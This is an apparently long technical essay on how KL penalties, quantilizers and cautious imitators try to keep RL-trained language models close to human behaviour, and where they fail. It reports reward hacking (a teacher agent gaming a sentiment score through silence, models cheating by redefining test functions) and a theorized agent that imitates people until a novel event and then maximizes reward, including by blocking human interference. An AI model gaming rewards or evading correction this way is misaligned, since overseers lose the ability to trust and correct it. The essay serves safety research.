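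- **Weak checking.** Dishonest answers pass. Post-training may have rewarded similar shortcuts, so the model takes them when they are available, including on easy tasks.
- **Novelty.** The model's learned values do not reach the situation, so it takes a harmful step that it would have refused in a familiar form. This should happen even when the task is easy and the checking is good.

METR's result can be explained without novelty. Skilled workers have done its tasks or can estimate how long they take, so a solution need not be new to anybody. The Erdős problems are a rough contrast. They are harder and certainly more novel, but the checker accepts only a valid proof of the exact conjecture, and most attempts ran out of money before producing one. Strict checking evidently stopped any cheating from succeeding, but this does not show whether the model would have cheated if it could.

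An experiment could separate the effects of three factors by giving a model each task in eight versions, one for each combination of an easy or hard honest solution, a strict checker or one with a gap the model can find, and a familiar or unfamiliar kind of solution. Researchers could set the tasks in invented worlds like Yuan and colleagues' string functions, train the model to refuse a harmful shortcut in some of these worlds, and test whether it also refuses in others.

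The awkward part is that unfamiliar tasks are usually harder too. The researchers would have to adjust the hints or the time allowed until the model solved the familiar and unfamiliar tasks equally often with the gap closed, say 80% of the time in the easy versions and 20% in the hard ones. They would then count every attempt at the shortcut, whether or not it worked, and fit

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b₁D + b₂W + b₃N,

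where p is the chance that the model attempts the shortcut, and D, W and N are 1 if the task is hard, weakly checked or novel, and 0 otherwise. A large b₃ with the other two near zero would point to novelty. Terms for combinations matter as well, since novelty might do harm only where the checking is weak.

About 400 runs, or 50 for each version, would be enough for the three comparisons. Each comparison needs about 200 runs on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 10% and a 20% rate of misbehaviour at the usual 5% significance level, and every run counts towards all three. But repeated runs on one task tend to resemble each other, so the researchers would need many different tasks. Estimating the effects of combinations would also take more data.

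A simpler test would help to interpret the result. After a model takes a harmful shortcut inside an unfamiliar plan, the researchers could describe the same step in plain words in a new conversation and ask the model to carry it out. If the model refuses, its values covered the act but it failed to recognize the act in the new plan, as the novelty explanation predicts. If it complies, the plan's unfamiliarity was not the problem.

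## How a KL penalty ties a trained model to its base model

During RL, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the model and its base model. The penalty encourages the clerk's model to stay close to what it learned from human text, but only as measured by KL divergence, and by that measure an answer that nobody has ever written can be very close.

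### How the divergence measures distance

Let β(y | x) be the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y | x) the probability after further training. The KL divergence is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(y | x) ln[π(y | x) / β(y | x)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The ratio inside the logarithm is the factor by which training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. The sum averages its logarithm over the answers that the trained model gives, and it is zero only if the two models agree.

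Take a base model that answers the clerk with a standard packing algorithm 99% of the time and an unusual one 1% of the time. If training makes the two equally likely, then

KL(π‖β) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats.

The order matters, because KL(β‖π) is only about 0.64 nats here.

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) interpret KL(π‖β) as evidence about which model wrote an answer. If someone reads the trained model's answer without knowing which of the two models wrote it, KL(π‖β) is the average evidence they gain that it was the trained one. An average of 1.61 nats corresponds to multiplying the odds by about five.

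Cohen and colleagues also explain why a cautious developer might prefer KL to a plain difference in probability. Raising the chance of a disaster from one in a billion to 1% changes it by one percentage point, and so does raising the chance of a harmless event from 50% to 51%, but the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats for the disaster and 0.0002 for the harmless event.

For a language model, the divergence over a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so small divergences can add up to a large total over a long answer.

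### The penalized objective and its solution

With the penalty, training aims to maximize

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π‖β),

where E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the trained model's answers and λ is the price of one nat in units of reward. This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = β(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

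*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Rearranging the solution gives r = λ ln(π*/β) + λ ln Z, and substituting this for r turns the objective into

J(π) = λ ln Z − λ · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, so J is greatest when the second term is zero, which happens only if π = π*.

In the clerk's example, suppose the unusual algorithm earns a reward of 1 and the standard one earns 0. The best policy then raises the probability of the unusual algorithm from 1% to 2.7% when λ = 1, to 60% when λ = 0.2, and to 99.6% when λ = 0.1.

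*From Approximation to Emergence* explains that when the reward comes from a reward model, the reference is usually a copy of the base model that has already trained on examples of good answers, rather than the raw base model. The formulas are the same for any fixed reference, but the penalty then measures distance from that copy, which is not quite the same as distance from the base model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the solution as an application of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior over texts, the factor exp(r/λ) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Their example uses λ = 1 and a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the base model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. A smaller λ makes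 the same reward count as stronger evidence.

Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes reward produces the single highest-scoring text every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Milder forms had appeared in earlier experiments on translation, summarization and story-writing, where the text became less fluent and more repetitive. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account gives little guidance on choosing λ. It also does not explain why, in one large experiment, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

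### What the penalty guarantees

An answer with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability under a KL penalty. If β(y | x) is zero, any positive π(y | x) makes the divergence infinite, and no finite reward can offset that. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states this condition for groups of answers. The condition rarely matters for a language model, which gives every token some probability.

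For improbable outcomes, the guarantee takes the form of a cost. Let an outcome, such as "the answer contains a valid proof", have probability p under the base model and q under the trained one. Then

KL(π‖β) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The two sides are equal if training changes only how often the outcome happens and keeps the relative odds among valid proofs, and among failures, the same. As q approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches ln(1/p).

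| Chance under the base model | Nats to make it near certain | Nats to make it happen half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 22,000 | 10.0 | 4.3 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | 13.1 |

Ten nats of divergence are therefore enough to turn a 1-in-22,000 event into a near certainty. The penalty subtracts λ from the reward for each nat rather than capping the total, so training moves further from the base model whenever the reward gained exceeds the added penalty. If an outcome adds 1 to the reward and λ is 0.1, the best policy raises its probability from 1 in 22,000 to about one half. An outcome that starts at one in a million rises only to about 2%.

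The solution also preserves the base model's relative odds between answers with equal reward, since it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose 30% of the tight packing algorithms the base model would write leave the clinic's medicines until last. If these score the same as the others, their share after training is still 30%. If they pack slightly better and their reward is 0.1 higher, a λ of 0.1 raises their share to 54%, and a λ of 0.01 raises it to nearly 100%. The penalty can therefore slow the drift towards a harmful method, but it does not discourage one that the base model already writes fairly often.

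### Why a new result can be close to the base model

If the base model finds a proof once in 1,000 samples, a model trained to produce it every time has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the base model on that prompt. This figure doesn't depend on the proof's length or on whether anyone has seen it before. Averaged over a 500-token answer, it is about 0.014 nats per token, compared with the 1 nat of ordinary surprisal per token assumed earlier.

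The divergence is small because it depends on the total probability of all the valid proofs, however they are worded. Training the model to produce one particular 500-token text every time would give a divergence of about 500 nats. The divergence can also be large when the output contains nothing new. If a base model answers English questions in French one time in a million, training it to always answer them in French gives a divergence of 13.8 nats, twice that of the proof.

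GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture about trees in one of three attempts. If that is close to its true success rate, a copy trained to find the proof every time would have a KL divergence from Astra of only about ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats on that prompt. Its divergence from Astra's base model is unknown and could be much larger.

Developers can get a similar effect without any training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a scorer keeps the best. To find the cost, give every answer its rank among the base model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The rank u of a random sample is uniform, and the best of n samples has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of ln[n·u^(n−1)] under that density, which is

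ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this is about 5.9 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, showed that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers had used it as an exact value. The bound is close to the true KL divergence when each answer is so improbable that the n samples rarely include duplicates. If the model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

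The bound can also be loose when the scorer only marks proofs right or wrong. With a success rate of one in 1,000, best-of-1,000 returns a valid proof 63% of the time. If ties are broken at random, the divergence is about 3.7 nats. Reliable success takes more samples, and the divergence approaches the full 6.9 nats as n grows.

The total also doesn't show which part of an answer has changed. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers a training scheme with no answer key, in which the model earns reward when its final answer agrees with the majority of its other attempts. The easiest way to earn that reward is to give the same final answer every time. The penalty adds up over tokens, so settling on one final answer adds much less to it than changing the reasoning throughout. If the base model gives a particular answer 10% of the time and training raises this to 99%, that adds about 2.2 nats.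 A change of 0.05 nats at each of 500 reasoning tokens would add 25.

### Quantilizers

Another way to tie a system to familiar behaviour is to limit how much more often it may take each action than it would under a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. Jessica Taylor proposed this while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks actions by expected value and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

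Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines quantilization formally. Apart from a small adjustment at the cutoff, an action a in the top fraction q has probability β(a)/q, and every other action has probability 0. So no action is more than 1/q times as likely under π as under β, and KL(π‖β) is at most ln(1/q).

This cap limits harms that the ranking overlooks. If the base distribution causes an average hidden harm of k per decision, a q-quantilizer causes at most k/q on average. So if people planning deliveries would delay a clinic's medicines one time in 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most one time in 1,000. Taylor proved that no other strategy has a better worst-case guarantee when the ranking can overstate an action's value by any amount but understate it by at most a fixed amount.

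A cap on KL divergence protects less against rare disasters than a quantilizer does, because it limits only an average. A quantilizer with q = 1/22,000 has a divergence of at most 10 nats and could raise the probability of a disaster from 10⁻³⁰ to at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Another policy within the same 10 nats could cause the disaster about 15% of the time if nearly all of its divergence came from that one outcome. Best-of-n sampling, like a quantilizer, limits how much more likely any answer can become. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so selection makes it at most n times as likely.

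Quantilizers can still produce novel answers. If the base model writes an unpublished algorithm once in 1,000 attempts and that algorithm ranks highest, a 0.001-quantilizer would write it nearly every time. MIRI expects quantilizers over human actions to produce fewer extraordinary strategies than full optimizers, reducing both the benefits and the risks of advanced AI.

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the quality of its base distribution, and it weakens over repeated decisions. Ten successive choices by a 0.1-quantilizer could make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely. Applying the cap to a whole answer avoids this compounding within the answer, but a 0.001-quantilizer then needs about 1,000 samples for each answer. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this gives little extra optimization for the compute it uses and would probably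 not compete with a larger model trained for longer.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the stated reward differed from the real goal. In one, the simulated robot Hopper was supposed to move forwards but earned reward for leaning forwards. Agents that maximized the stated reward exploited it in all three games and did badly at the real goal. Quantilizers did better than these agents. A 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation of the human players in the robot game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

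### Which training recipes keep the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models used RL with a KL penalty towards a predictive base model. Published recipes for reasoning models have varied widely since then. GRPO originally included the penalty, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) says it is key to stabilizing training and preserving general abilities. GRPO applies the penalty to each token separately and ignores the large penalties a token can lead to later in the text, so training does not optimize exactly for the solution π*.

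Some recipes drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source RL system, leaves it out because models that learn to reason at length move far from their starting point anyway, which makes the restriction unnecessary. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, includes the penalty in its formula but sets the coefficient to 0. GRPO still clips each update, which limits how far the model moves from a recent version of itself, but many small steps can add up to a large distance from the base model.

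Other recipes keep a very small penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter model, and *Through the Valley* (2025), which studies long reasoning in small models, uses 0.0001. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent collapse.

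Such coefficients do little to restrict novelty. If a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one, a coefficient of 0.001 cancels that advantage only at 1,000 nats, twice the surprisal of an ordinary 500-token answer. Even at 0.04, the coefficient *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses in its GRPO baseline, the limit is 25 nats, which corresponds to an event with a probability of 1 in 72 billion. These figures are rough because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers. The penalty in that baseline measures distance from the model that generated the latest batch of data, because the model trains from scratch and has no earlier reference.

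DeepSeek also replaces the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does something similar, because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate the training and the model stops improving. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* works out the effect of such resets. If each round reaches its best policy and the next round starts from there, the factors multiply, and after m rounds

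π(y | x) ∝ β(y | x) · exp(m · r(x, y)/λ).

Ten rounds with λ = 0.1 therefore end up where a single round with λ = 0.01 would. In practice, a round may stop well short of its best policy, so the tie to the base model probably loosens by less than this.

The reported effects of removing the penalty are mixed. *APO* (2025) found that an image-and-text model learned reasoning tasks faster without it but did worse on general benchmarks. It therefore weakens the penalty for correct answers to harder problems. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 53.4% across five tests with the penalty and 54.0% without it. Hubinger and colleagues reported earlier, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. Most of these recipes are for open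 models, so the leading commercial systems could use different settings.

### Whether RL stays close without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that RL tends to stay near the base model by itself. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on answers from another source. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL runs used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with RL kept much more of their earlier ability.

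On the new task, the RL-trained models also had a smaller KL divergence from the base model. To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four algorithms on the science questions. The two that trained on the model's own answers stayed closer to the base model than the two that used outside answers, whether or not the algorithm also learned from wrong answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues start their explanation with a policy that samples from the base model and discards every wrong answer. Among all policies that are always right, this one has the smallest KL(π‖β), which equals ln(1/p), where p is the base model's success rate. If the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the penalized solution approaches this policy as λ shrinks to zero. They prove that RL by policy gradient (which raises the probability of sampled answers in proportion to their reward) converges to the closest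 always-right policy that the model can represent. The theorem assumes a finite set of answers and a mathematically convenient family of policies, assumptions that real neural networks do not satisfy exactly.

The evidence that KL divergence determines forgetting is weaker than it may seem. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), cites an R² of 0.96, but that figure comes from a small network classifying images of digits, and the R² for the language models was 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL moved models less and caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting across all its runs was only 0.52. Shenfeld and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds at the scale of leading models.

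These results are compatible with *DAPO*'s remark that reasoning models move far from their starting point. If the base model rarely succeeds, even the closest successful policy can be far away, and training for longer and longer reasoning leaves many tokens over which divergence can accumulate. If the base model succeeds fairly often, RL can produce something new while staying close. When the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the closest policy that always solves it is 6.9 nats away, whether the solution is widely known or has never been published.

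## When a KL penalty fails to limit novel behaviour

Developers use a KL penalty to keep the trained model acting roughly as people would, but the penalty measures distance from the base model, which only imitates the people who wrote its training text. In a situation unlike any in that text, the base model's predictions of what a person would do are uncertain, and it gives some probability to acts that no person would commit. RL can then make those acts common while the KL divergence from the base model stays small. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this claim for an idealized imitator and report a mild case of the effect in a real language model.

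### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Let τ be the policy of the trusted people and β the base model that imitates them. Pretraining makes KL(τ‖β) small. This is an average over what people do, so it penalizes the base model heavily for giving low probability to common human actions, but hardly at all for giving a small probability to actions people never take.

Suppose the people a base model imitates (τ) never forge a signature, but the base model (β) does so in one reply in 1,000. KL(τ‖β) is then only 0.001 nats, so removing the flaw would barely lower the model's pretraining loss. RL that raises the forgery rate to 10% moves the trained model π just 0.37 nats from the base model, as measured by KL(π‖β). But its divergence from the people, KL(π‖τ), is infinite because they never forge. Being close to the base model therefore doesn't guarantee being close to people, even if the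 base model imitates them well.

### What a switch costs after an unprecedented event

The theorem concerns an ideal predictor known as Solomonoff induction. It gives every computer program that could predict the next action a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. After each action, it multiplies every program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that action. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. Trusted people choose the early actions, so the predictor learns to imitate them.

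Now let E be an event that has never happened, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes it. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program s that predicts the people's actions. Write a second program, s′, that copies s until E happens and from then on follows a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward.
2. The extra code takes at most Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d bits. K(U) covers the reward function, K(u) covers a number that specifies how much reward the plan must reach, and d is a constant for the code that searches for the plan. So s′ starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of s.
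3. Until E happens, s and s′ make identical predictions. No observation can favour one over the other, and the ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. This holds for every s. When E happens, programs that now maximize reward therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. The imitator thus gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio never exceeds Δ bits, and neither does its average, the KL divergence.

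A bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If Δ is 25 bits, the reward-maximizing programs hold about one part in 34 million of the weight, and the switch adds at most 17.3 nats of KL divergence. Based on its proof, the 2024 preprint should multiply Δ by ln 2, but it divides instead, which gives a bound of 36 nats. The printed bound is still true, but looser than necessary.

The 17.3 nats cover everything the agent does after the switch, however long it runs. The agent can imitate people until E happens without using any of this KL allowance, then use all of it at once. The bound is the same whether the people it imitates were careful or reckless.

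It is unclear how large Δ would be in practice. Cohen and colleagues call d small because it covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, but ordinary code for these could easily take 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. At that size, if success adds 1 to the reward, a penalty coefficient of 0.04 would rule out the switch, but the 0.001 used for DeepSeek-R1 would not.

More training data hardly helps, because k, the number of human actions the imitator has seen, does not appear in the bound. More data can only make simple events no longer new, so that E has to be a more complicated one, and this happens extremely slowly. However much data there is, some future event will have a short description, such as "the trillionth step". Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.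 They see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to keep a reward high is to stop people from interfering with it. This is more plausible for an agent that acts in the world for years than for a program that packs vans. The second is that real networks resemble the ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative result. They defend using it as a model of very careful, open-minded reasoning, which better learning systems should approach.

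Some neural imitators err in the opposite direction. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate experts at robot tasks. Away from the demonstrations the networks became more certain, with the spread of their predicted actions, σ, shrinking almost to zero. For such policies the KL divergence contains the term

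(difference between the two average actions)² / (2σ²).

A difference of 0.1 adds 0.5 nats to the penalty when σ is 0.1, but 5,000 nats when σ is 0.001. The penalty therefore kept the learner close to the imitator's poor guesses in situations where the imitator had no data. Using an imitator that became less certain away from its data fixed the problem. So in a new situation a network may rule out too little or too much, and the theorem describes only the first case.

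### The teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice using Mixtral, an open language model that had only been pretrained. In a chat between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's lines and an RL agent wrote the teacher's. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as reward. Each chat ended at 256 tokens.

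Mixtral was also the agent's base model. The researchers first applied a fixed penalty to each nat of KL divergence, as developers usually do, but could not find a penalty that worked. A low penalty stopped constraining the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and a high one kept it from learning anything. They then built the agent so that its total KL divergence over a chat could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

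One could imagine the agent learning to encourage the student. Instead it learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, which the classifier scored as neutral, 0.5, and silent turns are so short that many of them fit into 256 tokens. The 20-nat agent also removed the blank lines between turns to fit in more. The 10-nat agent could not afford that and managed silence only some of the time. GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts:

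| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues infer that the agents moved further from human teachers than from Mixtral. Ten nats of KL divergence can make a 1-in-22,000 event certain, and they doubt that even one teaching conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. That is a guess about the training data, and the 1-in-22,000 figure applies only to something the agent does every time. If the 10-nat agent falls silent in half of its chats, the starting probability could be as low as about one in two billion. For a 20-nat agent that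 is always silent, it could be one in 485 million. The inference needs silence to be that rare among real teachers, which may be true but hasn't been checked.

The experiment also differs from the theorem, which requires an unprecedented event. The agent instead behaved strangely in an ordinary chat, so the result is closer to the clerk's case in that familiar input led to unusual output. The experiment shows that RL can find a simple behaviour the base model has not ruled out and make it the norm. It does not test the argument's claim that nearly reward-maximizing policies are simple, because silence would be simple whatever the reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a rude teacher is a mild failure and that current systems are too weak to show the failure they predict.

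### Why the total matters more than the average

Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicts more silence, so the agent can stay silent while adding little further divergence. The proof has the same structure, with a single increase in KL divergence followed by a long stretch that adds little.

The researchers then trained the agents further on 512-token chats with the same total KL budgets, so the average divergence per token had to fall. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget, although one might expect lower divergence per token to make the teachers more human-like.

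An average over tokens can therefore hide a complete change of behaviour. Twenty nats spread over 256 tokens is 0.08 nats per token, and over an agent's run of 100,000 tokens it is 0.0002. A developer watching that average would see almost perfect agreement with the base model. A fixed limit per token lets total divergence grow with the length of the run. At 0.01 nats per token, the agent could diverge by 1,000 nats over the same run, far more than the 17.3 in the example above. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total divergence instead.

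### When the reward contains extreme errors

The silent teacher's reward could not exceed 1 per reply. An unbounded reward allows a different failure, in which even the total KL divergence can be close to zero.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward's error. The error is light-tailed if large errors become exponentially rare, as with a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly, as with losses from natural disasters.

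To see why this matters, suppose the base model's answers have an error above t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or e^−t (a light one). Someone could raise the average reward by at least 10 by making such errors occur in a share 10/t of answers. The cost in KL divergence is:

| Errors made more common | Share of answers | Nats, heavy tail | Nats, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
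| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward errors are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence needed to reach a given average reward falls towards zero as the errors become larger and rarer. Kwa and colleagues prove that this holds for any heavy-tailed reward and any target average. The resulting policy has an enormous average reward and almost no divergence from the base model, but it is no more useful, because nearly all of its answers are the same as the base model's. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value V, loosening the penalty lets V rise without limit, provided V has no upper bound.

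They don't claim this failure is inevitable, because only some high-scoring policies are useless and RL with an ordinary penalty might well find others. They think it is more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. A bounded reward, such as one that marks answers right or wrong, prevents it altogether. The guarantee for light tails also needs the independence assumption, which they say real rewards seem to violate.

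Tests on two small reward models suggest that their errors are light-tailed. One model's scores for 16,000 chat model answers roughly followed a bell curve. A direct search for extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Giving the best answer it found 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Errors could be distributed differently for an optimizer with a wider range of actions, such as an agent whose reward is money.

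### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

A KL penalty on actions can also stay small when those actions greatly change where the agent spends its time. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions in a day of deliveries, the first of which is whether to work from depot A or depot B. The base policy picks B one day in ten, and the trained agent always picks B but otherwise acts identically. The KL divergence between them is 2.3 nats on the first decision and zero on the other 999, an average of 0.0023 nats per decision. Yet the trained agent spends every day in places the base policy visits only one day in ten.

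*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares policies by their occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action. The two delivery agents' occupancy measures are about 2.3 nats apart. A budget on total KL would also detect the change, since the total is 2.3 nats as well.

Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π/β, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so χ² penalises a policy far more for making a few outcomes much more likely than β does. The heavy-tailed policy in the last row of the table above has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats and a χ² divergence of about 100 million.

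This choice allows a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the stated reward and the true one under the base policy. Let ΔR̃ and ΔR be the gains in stated and true reward, in units of their standard deviations under that policy. Then

ΔR ≥ [ΔR̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r.

In the clerk's case, suppose that one in 1,000 of the base model's algorithms packs tightly and that 30% of those delay the clinic's medicines. The stated reward is 1 for any tight algorithm, and the true reward is 1 only for a tight algorithm that doesn't delay the medicines, so r is about 0.84. Suppose also that two trained models always produce tight algorithms. The first keeps the base model's mix of tight algorithms, so its χ² is 999. The formula guarantees that at least 45% of its algorithms are acceptable, and 70% actually are. The second always delays the medicines. Its χ² is 3,332, and the formula no longer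 guarantees that any of its algorithms are acceptable. The two models' KL divergences are much closer, at 6.9 and 8.1 nats.

The experiments covered simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the training of a language model on human ratings. In the traffic task, the stated reward was average speed and the true reward was commuting time. Penalties on occupancy measures gave better results on the true reward in all four tasks, and χ² was usually less sensitive than KL to the choice of coefficient. In some tasks, it was hard to tune a penalty on actions to stop the exploitation while still letting the policy improve. However, nobody can compute an occupancy measure exactly in a realistic setting, so the method relies on another network to estimate it.

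In the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, one participant suggests that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, keeping the text natural, but that a model can still write elegant paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat. The original poster is more hopeful, because training methods that change behaviour in small steps seem to make wildly unexpected solutions less likely, even though people care about how much the outcomes change.

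### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL constraint but changing the base model. Their proposal uses a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps a set of models of the person that are still plausible given the evidence, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Because the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

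| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver medicines first | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Deliver them at midday | 30% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Deliver them last | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Ask the person | | | | 30% |

If an ordinary Bayesian imitator found the three models equally plausible, it would average the columns and give the harmful plan 10%, which RL could then increase. The cautious imitator gives the plan zero probability, so no policy with a finite KL divergence from that imitator can ever choose it. More generally, if the true model of the person is in the set of plausible models, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the person. Adjusting the parameter that sets how many models count as plausible can make the chance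 of excluding the true one as small as desired. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

This method requires the imitator to ask questions, which provably become rarer over time because the sum over all steps of the cubed probability of asking is finite. In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants to three travel clients who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It had about half a million models of the travel agent to consider. Over 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 questions on average, roughly 4% of the times when a client wanted a recommendation, and no client quit in 20 runs.

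That example is tiny, and no one knows how to compute the imitator for a language model. Training several models and taking the minimum might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a disaster is possible, because a handful of models could all miss the same possibility. A similar later theory, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), has the agent act alone in states close to ones it has already asked about and consult a mentor in all others. A test based on how familiar the state is would not flag the clerk's opening request, although it might flag the half-finished algorithm.

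A deeper objection is that the remedy may forbid the novelty people want. In the forum replies to Cohen and colleagues, one reader says the plan works until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Another argues that rewards extend further than behaviour, since a person can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of some of the steps towards it. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this, and expect performance that is decently superhuman rather than the best possible. The clerk could still get an unpublished algorithm if people might plausibly have written each part of it, but the imitator would ask before taking a step that no person would plausibly take.

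Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of people would itself threaten human extinction, and conclude that all six fail. The danger Cohen and Hutter describe comes from RL on top of imitation.

### Tests since 2024

Later experiments have mostly tested whether a KL penalty stops reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports RL on programming tasks in which a model could cheat by defining its own function for running the tests. Without a penalty, the cheating rate reached 49.8% under the instructions used in training. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but largely by preventing useful change as well, and accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of its level before RL.

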